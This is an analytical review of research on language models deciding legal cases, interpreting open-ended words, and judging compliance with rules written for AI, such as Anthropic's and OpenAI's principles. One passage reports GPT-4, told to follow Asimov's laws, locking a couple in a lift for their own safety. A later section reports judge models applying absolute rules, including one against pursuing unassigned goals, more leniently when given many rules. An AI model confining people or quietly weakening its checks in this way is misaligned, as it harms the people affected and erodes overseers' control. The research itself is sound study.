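Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, found the opposite pattern in GPT-4o, which behaved much like students who had taken part in the same experiment:

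| | Effect of the precedent | Effect of sympathy for the defendant |
|---|---|---|
| **Federal judges** | none detected | yes |
| **Students** | yes | no |
| **GPT-4o** | strong | no |

Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting GPT-4o to decide more like the judges, without success. They call it a formalist, meaning that it followed legal materials and disregarded everything else. In his 2026 lecture, Posner treated GPT-4o's resemblance to law students as a possible weakness and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" In their introduction, Posner and Saran say that whether GPT-4o was a better judge may depend less on progress in AI than on old disputes about what judges should do.

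The defendant's characteristics were irrelevant by design, so GPT-4o was right to ignore them on any view that takes the law seriously. The precedent was relevant but weak. If a lawyer could fairly distinguish it, GPT-4o, which it strongly affected, gave it too much weight, and the judges who put it aside may have applied the law better. The results do not establish how much weight the precedent deserved, so they cannot show that GPT-4o was more accurate than the judges overall.

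The experiments with human judges also produced conflicting results. Sympathy affected judges' decisions in the war crimes appeal but not in the car accident case. Both samples were small, and a war criminal's character may provoke more feeling than a motorist's.

### Law or justice on request

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested how people and language models decide cases when a rule leads to an unjust result. They ran six experiments with short invented cases and collected about 50,000 decisions. The participants were laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, and the models were GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

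Suppose, in a case of this kind, that a shopkeeper must give notice by 31 March to renew her lease, but she is in hospital that day and gives notice on 1 April. The landlord has lost nothing by the delay but wants the shop for a friend. People deciding such a case tend to give some weight to both the deadline and the hardship. Katz and Zamir found that the models did not balance the two. A model told to follow the law largely ignored justice, both in its decision and in its reasons, while a model told to decide according to justice disregarded the rule.

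Asking for reasons or supplying precedents affected the human participants but had little effect on the models. The models became somewhat less strict, though still far more rigid than people, when they were told to consider sympathy for the parties or asked to predict what a judge would decide instead of deciding for themselves. Because asking for a prediction had an effect, the models must have had some information about how judges depart from rules that they did not use when asked to follow the law.

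A court that used one of these models would therefore settle the conflict between law and justice through the wording of its prompt. If a clerk typed "apply the law", the model would end the shopkeeper's lease, but it would renew the lease if the clerk typed "decide justly". Either instruction could misstate the law because, as Schauer pointed out, legal systems differ on whether judges may make unlisted exceptions. Whoever writes the prompt has to know whether the court may consider one for the shopkeeper.

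The models' decisions also varied much less than people's. Katz and Zamir consider consistency generally a virtue in decision-making but also discuss its shortcomings. *AI and the Law*, a research page that describes the same experiments, proposes judging such systems by their accuracy, consistency, bias, sensitivity and persuasiveness, because many legal questions have no single provably correct answer. It also reports experiments on contracts in which one side faced hardship. People sometimes gave up their rights or shared the loss, while GPT-4o almost never shared it and treated strict enforcement as both legally and morally right.

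### When strictness helps

Strict application is mostly an advantage for a rule that officials are meant to apply as written. Someone who reads Wyoming's law and plans accordingly is badly served if almost a quarter of judges ignore it. A judge who avoids a cap on damages may think she is being kind, but the legislature chose the cap, and another injured person will receive less because his judge applied it. The case for strictness is weaker where the rule is defeasible. A model that followed only the words of the statute in *Riggs v. Palmer* would have let the murderer inherit.

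Whether strictness is a defect under a standard depends on which facts the model ignores. A model can rightly ignore a party's charm, which is irrelevant to reasonable care or significant relationship. Ignoring a fact that the standard makes relevant is a serious defect, but neither the accident case nor the war crimes appeal tests for it. Katz and Zamir come closer, because applying a standard often involves considering hardship and fairness. Their results under instructions to follow a rule don't show how the models would treat hardship if the law required them to consider it.

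A model could also weigh the relevant facts in the same way every time. Its decisions would be easy to predict, and people would have less reason to complain of unequal treatment. But its way of weighing the facts would become a rule that nobody had enacted, and some courts do not want their standards to develop in this way. *Rules Against Rulification* (Coenen, 2014) explains that the US Supreme Court has several times forbidden lower courts to develop subsidiary rules for applying a standard. A court that adopted one model to apply such a standard could violate this prohibition even if it wrote no rules itself.

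Sentencing shows how hard it is to measure accuracy under a standard. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared models' sentences with the average sentence that human judges gave. Every model was closer to the average than the judges were, and the study suggests that well-prompted models may therefore sentence more accurately. But suppose five judges give sentences of two, three, four, five and six years. The average is four years, and the judges differ from it by 1.2 years on average. A model that always says five years differs from it by only one year, so it beats the judges on this measure even if it considered nothing about the offender. Staying close to the average makes sentences more accurate if the judges' differences are mistakes, but not if the law allows any sentence in that range.

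Even when a judge makes the final decision, a model could narrow her discretion. Schwartz (2026), in *The art of judging in the era of AI*, calls this "discretion flattening". She worries that judges will have less room for independent judgment as AI analysis improves and becomes more persuasive. If many judges consulted the same model about South Dakota's standard, their decisions could converge even though no appeal court had said what the standard requires. For a related reason, Posner wants people to keep making the closest decisions. In his lecture he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

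### Newer models

Posner and Saran see a clear trend towards formalism, because GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro always followed the law while some other models did not. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) found a similar difference outside law, when people and models judged whether someone's share of a resource was fair. About half the time, people accepted a share that met only a relaxed guarantee of fairness. Most models accepted such shares far less often, and models with advanced reasoning almost never did. The difference matters for a standard like reasonableness, which depends partly on what a community thinks. A model that applies one strict test is easy to audit, but as the study points out, it does not represent a population that disagrees.

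A model that applies rules strictly may still treat people unequally. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) tested 16 models on 177,100 sets of case facts, in which legal experts had altered details to see whether the outcome changed, and reported widespread inconsistency and bias. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested whether models judged victims to be more moral than otherwise identical people, and whether a person's prestige affected unrelated judgments. Results varied between models, which overall did only modestly better than people. GPT-4o's indifference to sympathy in one war crimes appeal is therefore weak evidence about other models, other kinds of bias, or the same model on other cases.

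The best evidence on recent models comes from *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries and had lawyers write three judgments for each. One was the court's actual decision, one applied the statute without regard to the circumstances, and one relied on grounds that the law or the evidence did not support. The researchers then gave models 128 of the cases and checked which of the three judgments each model's outcome most resembled.

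| Model | Court's decision | Rigid judgment | Unsupported judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6** | 93.8% | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | 90.6% | 5.5% | 3.9% |
| **Grok 4.6** | 89.8% | 7.8% | 2.3% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 84.4% | 11.7% | 3.9% |
| **Qwen3.8-27B** | 54.7% | 14.8% | 30.5% |

Most misses by the four top-ranked commercial models were too rigid, with 39 of the 53 closest to the rigid judgment. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model that anyone can download, more often produced outcomes like the unsupported judgment. But the commercial models rarely missed, and GPT-5.6 did so only eight times. In most cases they reached a result like that of a court that had considered the circumstances.

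These scores may overstate how well the models decide cases. The cases were real and their recordings were public, so a model could have learned some of the outcomes in training, even though Tu and colleagues changed the participants' names. GPT-5.6 matched the court's sentence exactly in 85% of cases, which is surprisingly often for a decision that usually involves much discretion. The models also received the relevant statutes and comparable precedents, which somebody had already selected.

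Still, the results are compatible with those of Katz and Zamir. Criminal law usually requires the judge to consider the circumstances when choosing a sentence, so a model can be lenient there by following the law. The shopkeeper's lease has a deadline and no such requirement. A model that follows the legal text will therefore look flexible in criminal sentencing and rigid about the lease, and a more capable version may show both patterns more reliably.

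## Language models reading open-ended words

The experiments on the car accident and the war crimes appeal gave models whole cases to decide. A judge might instead decide the case herself and ask a model only what a disputed word covers. This could overcome an old obstacle to programming standards, which is that nobody can write down everything that makes a delay or a speed reasonable. Ordinary people apply the word "reasonable" every day, and a model trained on a vast amount of their writing may have learned how they do it.

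Some judges have already used language models to help interpret open-ended words. *Beyond Words* (Scher, 2025) describes an insurance dispute over whether installing a ground-level trampoline in a garden counted as "landscaping". Federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom found that one dictionary definition would exclude garden lights and another would exclude levelling a yard. He asked ChatGPT "as a lark", and its broader definition matched his own sense of the word, though the court decided the case on another ground. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman) cites a December 2025 survey in which 61.6% of the federal judges who replied had used at least one AI tool in their work.

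### Text and purpose in unseen stories

A model could match people's answers to a published experiment just by repeating answers from its training data. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, therefore wrote new versions of the stories that earlier researchers had used to test whether people follow a rule's text or its purpose. The new stories did not appear online until after the models' training data ended. In one, a well-behaved service dog breaks the text of a restaurant's ban on dogs but not its purpose, while a squawking parrot does the reverse.

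The researchers had 115 people, and 240 separate runs of each of four models, rate on a seven-point scale whether someone had broken the rule. The rule's text and purpose both affected the ratings of people and of every model. An unplanned result was that breaking the text raised people's ratings by 3.08 points in the old stories but only 2.78 in the new ones. The effect was also smaller in the new stories for all four models, which memory of published answers can hardly explain.

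Nunes and colleagues then tested four newer and cheaper models, varying the instructions and reversing the scale. The models' average ratings had a median correlation of 0.91 with people's, and the lowest was 0.775. Ratings that don't reflect purpose can still correlate highly with people's, because text and purpose agree in half of the stories. Suppose that breaking the text adds 3 points to people's ratings and defeating the purpose adds 2. Ratings based only on the text would then have a correlation of 3 / √(3² + 2²) = 0.83 with people's. Purpose did separately affect every model's ratings, which is better evidence that the models had learned something about rules.

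The models' answers varied less than people's. The typical spread of ratings for a story was 1.16 points among people and between 0.57 and 0.70 for the first four models, even though the researchers had adjusted the randomness of each model's output to match people as closely as possible.

### Simulated reasonable people

*The Silicon Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) begins with a television advertisement that showed a fighter jet as a prize for 7,000,000 Pepsi points. A business student acquired the points and claimed the jet. The court ruled against him, finding that no reasonable person would have taken the advertisement as an offer, but it had no evidence of how people had understood it. Arbel wanted to know whether language models could supply such evidence cheaply.

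He repeated three experiments with models in place of people and collected over 10,000 simulated judgments. Each judgment ran in a fresh session so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. He also varied details such as whether a precaution was common or rare. When judging negligence, some models, like people, gave more weight to what others usually do than to whether a precaution was worth its cost. They also reproduced lay people's formalistic view of contracts. Like people, they found more consent when someone had been lied to about something that mattered to the decision than when the lie concerned the nature of what the person was agreeing to.

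Arbel cautions that the models often responded to the same factors as people but weighted them differently, which can lead to different judgments when the factors conflict. Suppose people score a precaution from 0 to 1 on how common it is and on how good value it is, weight these scores at 0.6 and 0.4, and call someone careless for omitting any precaution with a total above 0.5. A cheap, effective precaution that few people take might score 0.3 and 0.9, for a total of 0.54. A model that used weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would get 0.42 and excuse the omission.

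In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco put 25 questions to 500 people and 26 models. They took 13 of the questions from Tobia's study of reasonableness and added others, such as how many minutes a police traffic stop should take. About half the people estimated the reasonable amount and the rest the ideal amount, while each model gave the reasonable amount 20 times. The models came fairly close to people's averages, but their answers were much more uniform, even though the researchers had removed extreme answers, which should have made people look more uniform than they were. Occasionally a model treated a variable standard as a fixed rule.

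The models also tended to favour the government and companies, and their answers were closer to those of respondents who were white, male, older and more educated. Patel and colleagues call these findings initial and say they need more systematic research.

A model that matched average opinion perfectly would still not be a substitute for a jury. Suppose 30% of people think a shop acted reasonably when it took 15 minutes to mop up a spill. A jury of twelve people chosen at random would include at least one person who holds this view about 98.6% of the time (1 − 0.7¹²), and the other jurors would have to respond to it. If a model always outputs ten minutes as the limit, running it twelve times produces no disagreement.

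### Hidden contract terms

These studies judge models by how well they match people's answers, but people can be wrong about the law. Arbel and Hoffman quote *Generative Misinterpretation*, by Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, which says bluntly that "there is no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning". If nobody has an independent way to check the answers, no experiment can show that a model interprets the law correctly.

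Arbel and Hoffman removed a negotiated term from real, signed contracts so that they could check readers' predictions against it. The term usually covered what should happen if some event occurred. Readers received the rest of the contract and a situation in which the missing term would matter, and had to predict what it had been.

| Readers | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| **Lay people** | about half |
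| **Law students** | slightly more than lay people |
| **Experienced lawyers** | 59% |
| **Language models** | 88% |

Random guessing would have been right about a quarter of the time. The models also did well on more than 100 other contracts. When the researchers rewrote a contract to reverse its direction, the predictions changed with it. When they withheld the contract, accuracy fell. They estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how deals work, and one-third from the contract's wording.

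The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual. They still did better than every group of people on the unusual terms. But unusual terms may well be more common in court, since parties with an ordinary deal have less to argue about. If half of disputed contracts had unusual terms, the models would be right about 80% of the time overall, and a party who had bargained for an unusual term would have a 40% chance of losing it.

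The test also measures something narrower than legal meaning. The hidden terms had been written, whereas in a real dispute about a gap the parties never wrote one. They may have stayed silent because they could not agree, and Arbel and Hoffman accept that there is then no shared preference to recover. Many open-ended statutes are similar. Parliament required "good character" without writing a full definition, and Hart's council had no view about toy cars for a model to reconstruct. Hiding terms therefore answers the objection where the parties had a deal in mind, but not where a word's application was unsettled from the start.

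### One question in two thousand wordings

Grimmelmann and colleagues also doubt that models measure anything reliably. They compare a judge questioning a chatbot to a consumer survey with one respondent and questions made up on the spot. Jonathan Choi tested the problem on a larger scale, with 2,000 paraphrases of the question in each of five legal scenarios. According to *Not ready for the bench* (2025), he found the answers unreliable, in ways that depended on the model, its training and how he processed its output. That paper's own tests showed similar instability, and even the best models only weakly predicted what native speakers would say.

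This can be true even though Nunes and colleagues found that text and purpose mattered under every set of instructions. They looked at patterns across many stories, while a court needs an answer in one case. If a new wording moves a model's rating of a service dog across the midpoint of a seven-point scale, from 4.3 to 3.7, the correlation between the model's ratings and people's ratings will hardly change, but the dog's owner will have gone from breaking the rule to keeping it.

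A judge could ask the question in all 2,000 wordings and count how often the model answers that the word applies. A count of 1,240 would give her a fairly stable figure of 62%, but it is unclear what this measures. It isn't the share of English speakers who would apply the word, or the probability that the word legally applies. Grimmelmann and colleagues make this point with an imaginary survey of breakfast cereal eaters about the temperature of the sun. A large, careful survey would give the same result every time, but it would not reveal the sun's actual temperature.

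Arbel and Hoffman propose that parties name in their contract the language model that will interpret it, just as they already choose which country's law applies. Neither side could then look for a favourable model once a dispute had begun, though someone would still have to word the question put to the model. This remedy is available only to people who sign an agreement, so it would not cover a defendant charged under an ambiguous criminal statute.

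### Predicting an answer and deciding a case

A later case shows how ordinary usage and the law can differ. In *United States v. Deleon*, a robber had pointed a gun at a cashier, and federal guidelines called for a longer sentence if he had "physically restrained" his victim. Judge Newsom asked three models what the phrase meant, ten times each. According to Scher, the answers varied in wording but consistently defined the phrase as requiring bodily contact or a physical device. The court still held that the robber had restrained the cashier, because the gun left him no choice but to stay where he was. Newsom agreed with the decision in full.

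Even if the models had captured ordinary usage perfectly, the court could still have been right, because ordinary usage is only one consideration. The guidelines contain their own definition of the phrase, with a list of examples that may or may not be complete, and judges also have to take account of earlier decisions.

The gap is smaller for a word like "reasonable", since the law leaves much of its application to ordinary people. But a juror has to decide how much care a particular driver owed after hearing both sides, and working out what most people would say doesn't settle that. She may conclude that most people are too forgiving, much as Judge Hand refused to defer to the custom of tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper*. If a model is trained to predict the majority's answer, hers counts as an error.

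A losing party can also answer a court's reasons, or ask an appeal court to reject them. If the court told him only that 70% of people would find against him, he could dispute only the percentage. Grimmelman and colleagues argue that society accepts judicial opinions because a judge has worked from the legal materials to a conclusion. A model can produce a persuasive opinion without that work, so a well-written opinion is no longer evidence that anyone did it. Scher adds that a judge who consults a chatbot may breach the ethical rule against *ex parte* communications, which are contacts about a case that exclude the parties.

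Scher also compared GPT-4 Turbo's judgments about whether a legal text was ambiguous with those of the courts in eight federal appeals, and they disagreed in four. With so few cases, the true rate of disagreement could be anywhere from about 16% to 84%, and the model is now old. The courts' findings are also an uncertain benchmark, because judges differ over how clear a text must be to count as unambiguous.

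A model's predictions can still help a lawyer advise a client on what a jury will probably say. A judge can also use a model, as she might use a survey, to check whether only judges share her idea of common sense.

### Rules that models have to follow

Developers now write open-ended rules for the models themselves. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model criticises and revises its answers using a written list of principles. A model also judges which of two answers fits a principle better, and the developers use these judgments in further training. If the judging model reads "harm" broadly, the trained model will tend to behave as if that were the only reading.

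*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) uses Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics to illustrate the problem. The first law forbids a robot to harm a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The researchers told GPT-4 that it was operating a lift under these laws during a lockdown for a deadly virus. When a couple who seemed unaware of the lockdown asked for the lobby, GPT-4 responded by locking them in the lift for their own safety.

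To measure how much room real principles leave for interpretation, He and colleagues turned 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution into rules. Five models then judged whether chatbot answers in real conversations complied. The researchers measured disagreement about each conversation by its entropy:

D = −Σ p(y) × log p(y)

Here p(y) is the share of models that gave verdict y. With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 0 if all five models agree, 0.72 if they split four to one, and 0.97 if they split three to two. For 20 of the 56 rules, the models disagreed in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that answers must indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit, they disagreed in more than 85%.

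Requiring all five models to agree is a demanding test. If each independently found compliance 85% of the time, all five would agree in only 44% of conversations, although any given pair would agree in about 75%. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar figure from another study, in which different systems applying the same constitution agreed 73% of the time. That is still a lot of disagreement for rules meant to determine how a model behaves.

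He and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to tell all five models to read the rules using one of 12 strategies adapted from legal interpretation, such as keeping narrowly to the text or reading broadly for purpose. They tested this on the five most disputed rules and 5,000 conversations. For every rule, disagreement was highest or nearly highest when the models received no strategy. Many strategies reduced disagreement over a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

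The other remedy was to revise the rule itself. One model applied all 12 strategies, and an automated editor rewrote the rule to reduce disagreement among the strategies. He and colleagues report that both remedies made judgments significantly more consistent.

They also claim that allowing fewer ways of reading a rule cannot increase the entropy, which is not true in general. Suppose that an action complies with a rule under nine of its ten permitted readings and violates it under the other, so the entropy is 0.47. If a developer bans eight of the nine readings under which the action complies, one reading remains on each side and the entropy rises to 1. Developers therefore need to test each restriction, as He and colleagues did.

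An editor can also get models to agree by replacing a rule with one that tests something else. If a limit of 200 words per answer replaced the rule about humanity's benefit, the models would agree almost every time, but they would be judging length as a proxy for benefit. Rewriting also does not remove open texture, since an editor can resolve doubts only about the kinds of conversation it has seen.

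### Scoring the ambiguity of a rule

Dong and colleagues also measure ambiguity by disagreement, but they designed their measure for human raters as well as simulated ones. Each rater says whether a policy permits a case and, separately, whether it prohibits it. A ban on using AI for homework, for example, does not clearly do either to a student who uses AI to quiz herself. The two answers combine into a number from 0 (prohibited) to 1 (permitted), with 0.5 for someone who answers no to both questions. If x is the average across raters, the disagreement about the case is

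d = 4 × x × (1 − x)

and the policy's score is the average of d over all the cases. Here is the park rule with ten invented raters, each of whom has a definite view:

| Object | Raters who would allow it | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Family car** | 0 | 0 |
| **Electric scooter** | 2 | 0.64 |
| **Bicycle** | 5 | 1 |

The rule scores 0.55. If the researchers added seven more cases as clear as the car, the score would fall to 0.16 without any change to the rule. Dong and colleagues therefore use their scores only to compare policies tested on the same cases with the same raters.

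The disagreement score reaches 1 when half the raters would allow something and half would forbid it, but also when every rater is undecided. The formula can be split into two parts that distinguish these cases. A council would want to know which case applies, because it needs to make a decision if raters are firmly divided over bicycles, but may only need to write a clearer sentence if they are all unsure.

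Hiring raters for every draft would be expensive, so Dong and colleagues had one model invent difficult cases and stakeholders, and another answer as each stakeholder. They compared the resulting scores with human ones only for university speech policies, where the correlation was substantial. The method also worked on policies worded to look clearer or vaguer than they were, while asking a model to rate the ambiguity directly did not. When the researchers first asked models to play a role and give a verdict, the range of answers was too narrow, so they had to add a step in which the model describes each stakeholder's values. Given what Patel and colleagues found, the simulated stakeholders may still agree more than real ones would.

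Dong and colleagues then found that more ambiguous statements did not attract broader support in two large public discussions, contrary to the common belief that vague wording helps people compromise. Ambiguity seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents. Politicians negotiating a bill may behave differently, since they can trade votes and leave the details to a court.

### Readings that nobody sees

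Scores like these depend on comparing several readers, but most people ask one model once. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) examines what happens when a term has several legitimate meanings and the model settles on one, bypassing the arguments people would normally have about it. In 2023 an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library catalogue under a law against books that depict "sex acts". Parents and librarians could reasonably disagree about whether a vague paragraph in a novel depicts such an act, but a list of books to remove does not show where they would have disagreed. Even the nationality program of 1986 attached its assumption of good character to its answer, so a reader knew somebody still had to check that assumption.

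Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that a model settling an ambiguity differs from a person doing so, because the model can spread one reading across a huge number of decisions, users often take its answer as final, and the answer usually lacks the identifiable author and appeal procedure that come with an official interpretation. Their argument is conceptual, so it does not establish how often this causes harm, and they accept that a model often has to choose a meaning to be useful. It would be reasonable to ask at least that a model report its choice whenever another reading would change the result.

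A model's reading of a rule can also depend on which other rules it is given at the same time. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 500 conversations and 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave. The models judged whether the conversations violated each rule, first with that rule alone and then with all 57 together. Depending on the model, the verdicts changed significantly for 65% to 79% of the rules, nearly always towards fewer violations when all 57 were given.

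In one conversation, a user asked whether melatonin was safe for a ten-year-old, and the chatbot replied that it was generally considered safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged the reply as a violation when it was given only a rule against giving regulated advice. It flagged no violations when it was given the whole set of rules.

When the models had to judge every rule in a single response, their overall verdict almost always matched the individual ones. They had applied the rules themselves more leniently, rather than combining their verdicts incorrectly.

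Liao and colleagues call a model inconsistent if its verdict on the whole set of rules differs from the most severe verdict it gives on any rule separately. By this measure, models were inconsistent on roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules and 40–80% with all 57. Part of the rise may come from errors accumulating across the separate checks. If a model that sees one rule at a time wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations under each rule, and these errors are independent, it will flag about 44% of harmless conversations under at least one of the 57 rules. The comparison of verdicts on the same rule, given alone and with others, avoids this problem, so it is better evidence of leniency.

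Leniency can be appropriate. Lawyers read a statute as a whole, and Fuller criticized theories that interpret one word at a time. A rule about being helpful might properly soften a rule about being cautious. But developers intend some rules to be absolute. One rule forbids a model from pursuing goals other than those it was given, and all six models were less likely to find a violation of it when it appeared in the larger set. Legislatures and courts usually state which provision takes priority, whereas the models' own priorities were only implicit in their judgments.

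Requiring a verdict on every rule reduced inconsistency in three of the models and increased it in two. Training worked better. Liao and colleagues trained one model to make its verdicts on the full set agree with its separate verdicts, which can substantially reduce the inconsistency, and rewriting the rules to make their relationships explicit also helped. They point out that training the separate verdicts to match those on the full set would also have produced a consistent model, but a more lenient one, so a developer has to decide which rules may qualify others before choosing which verdicts to train.
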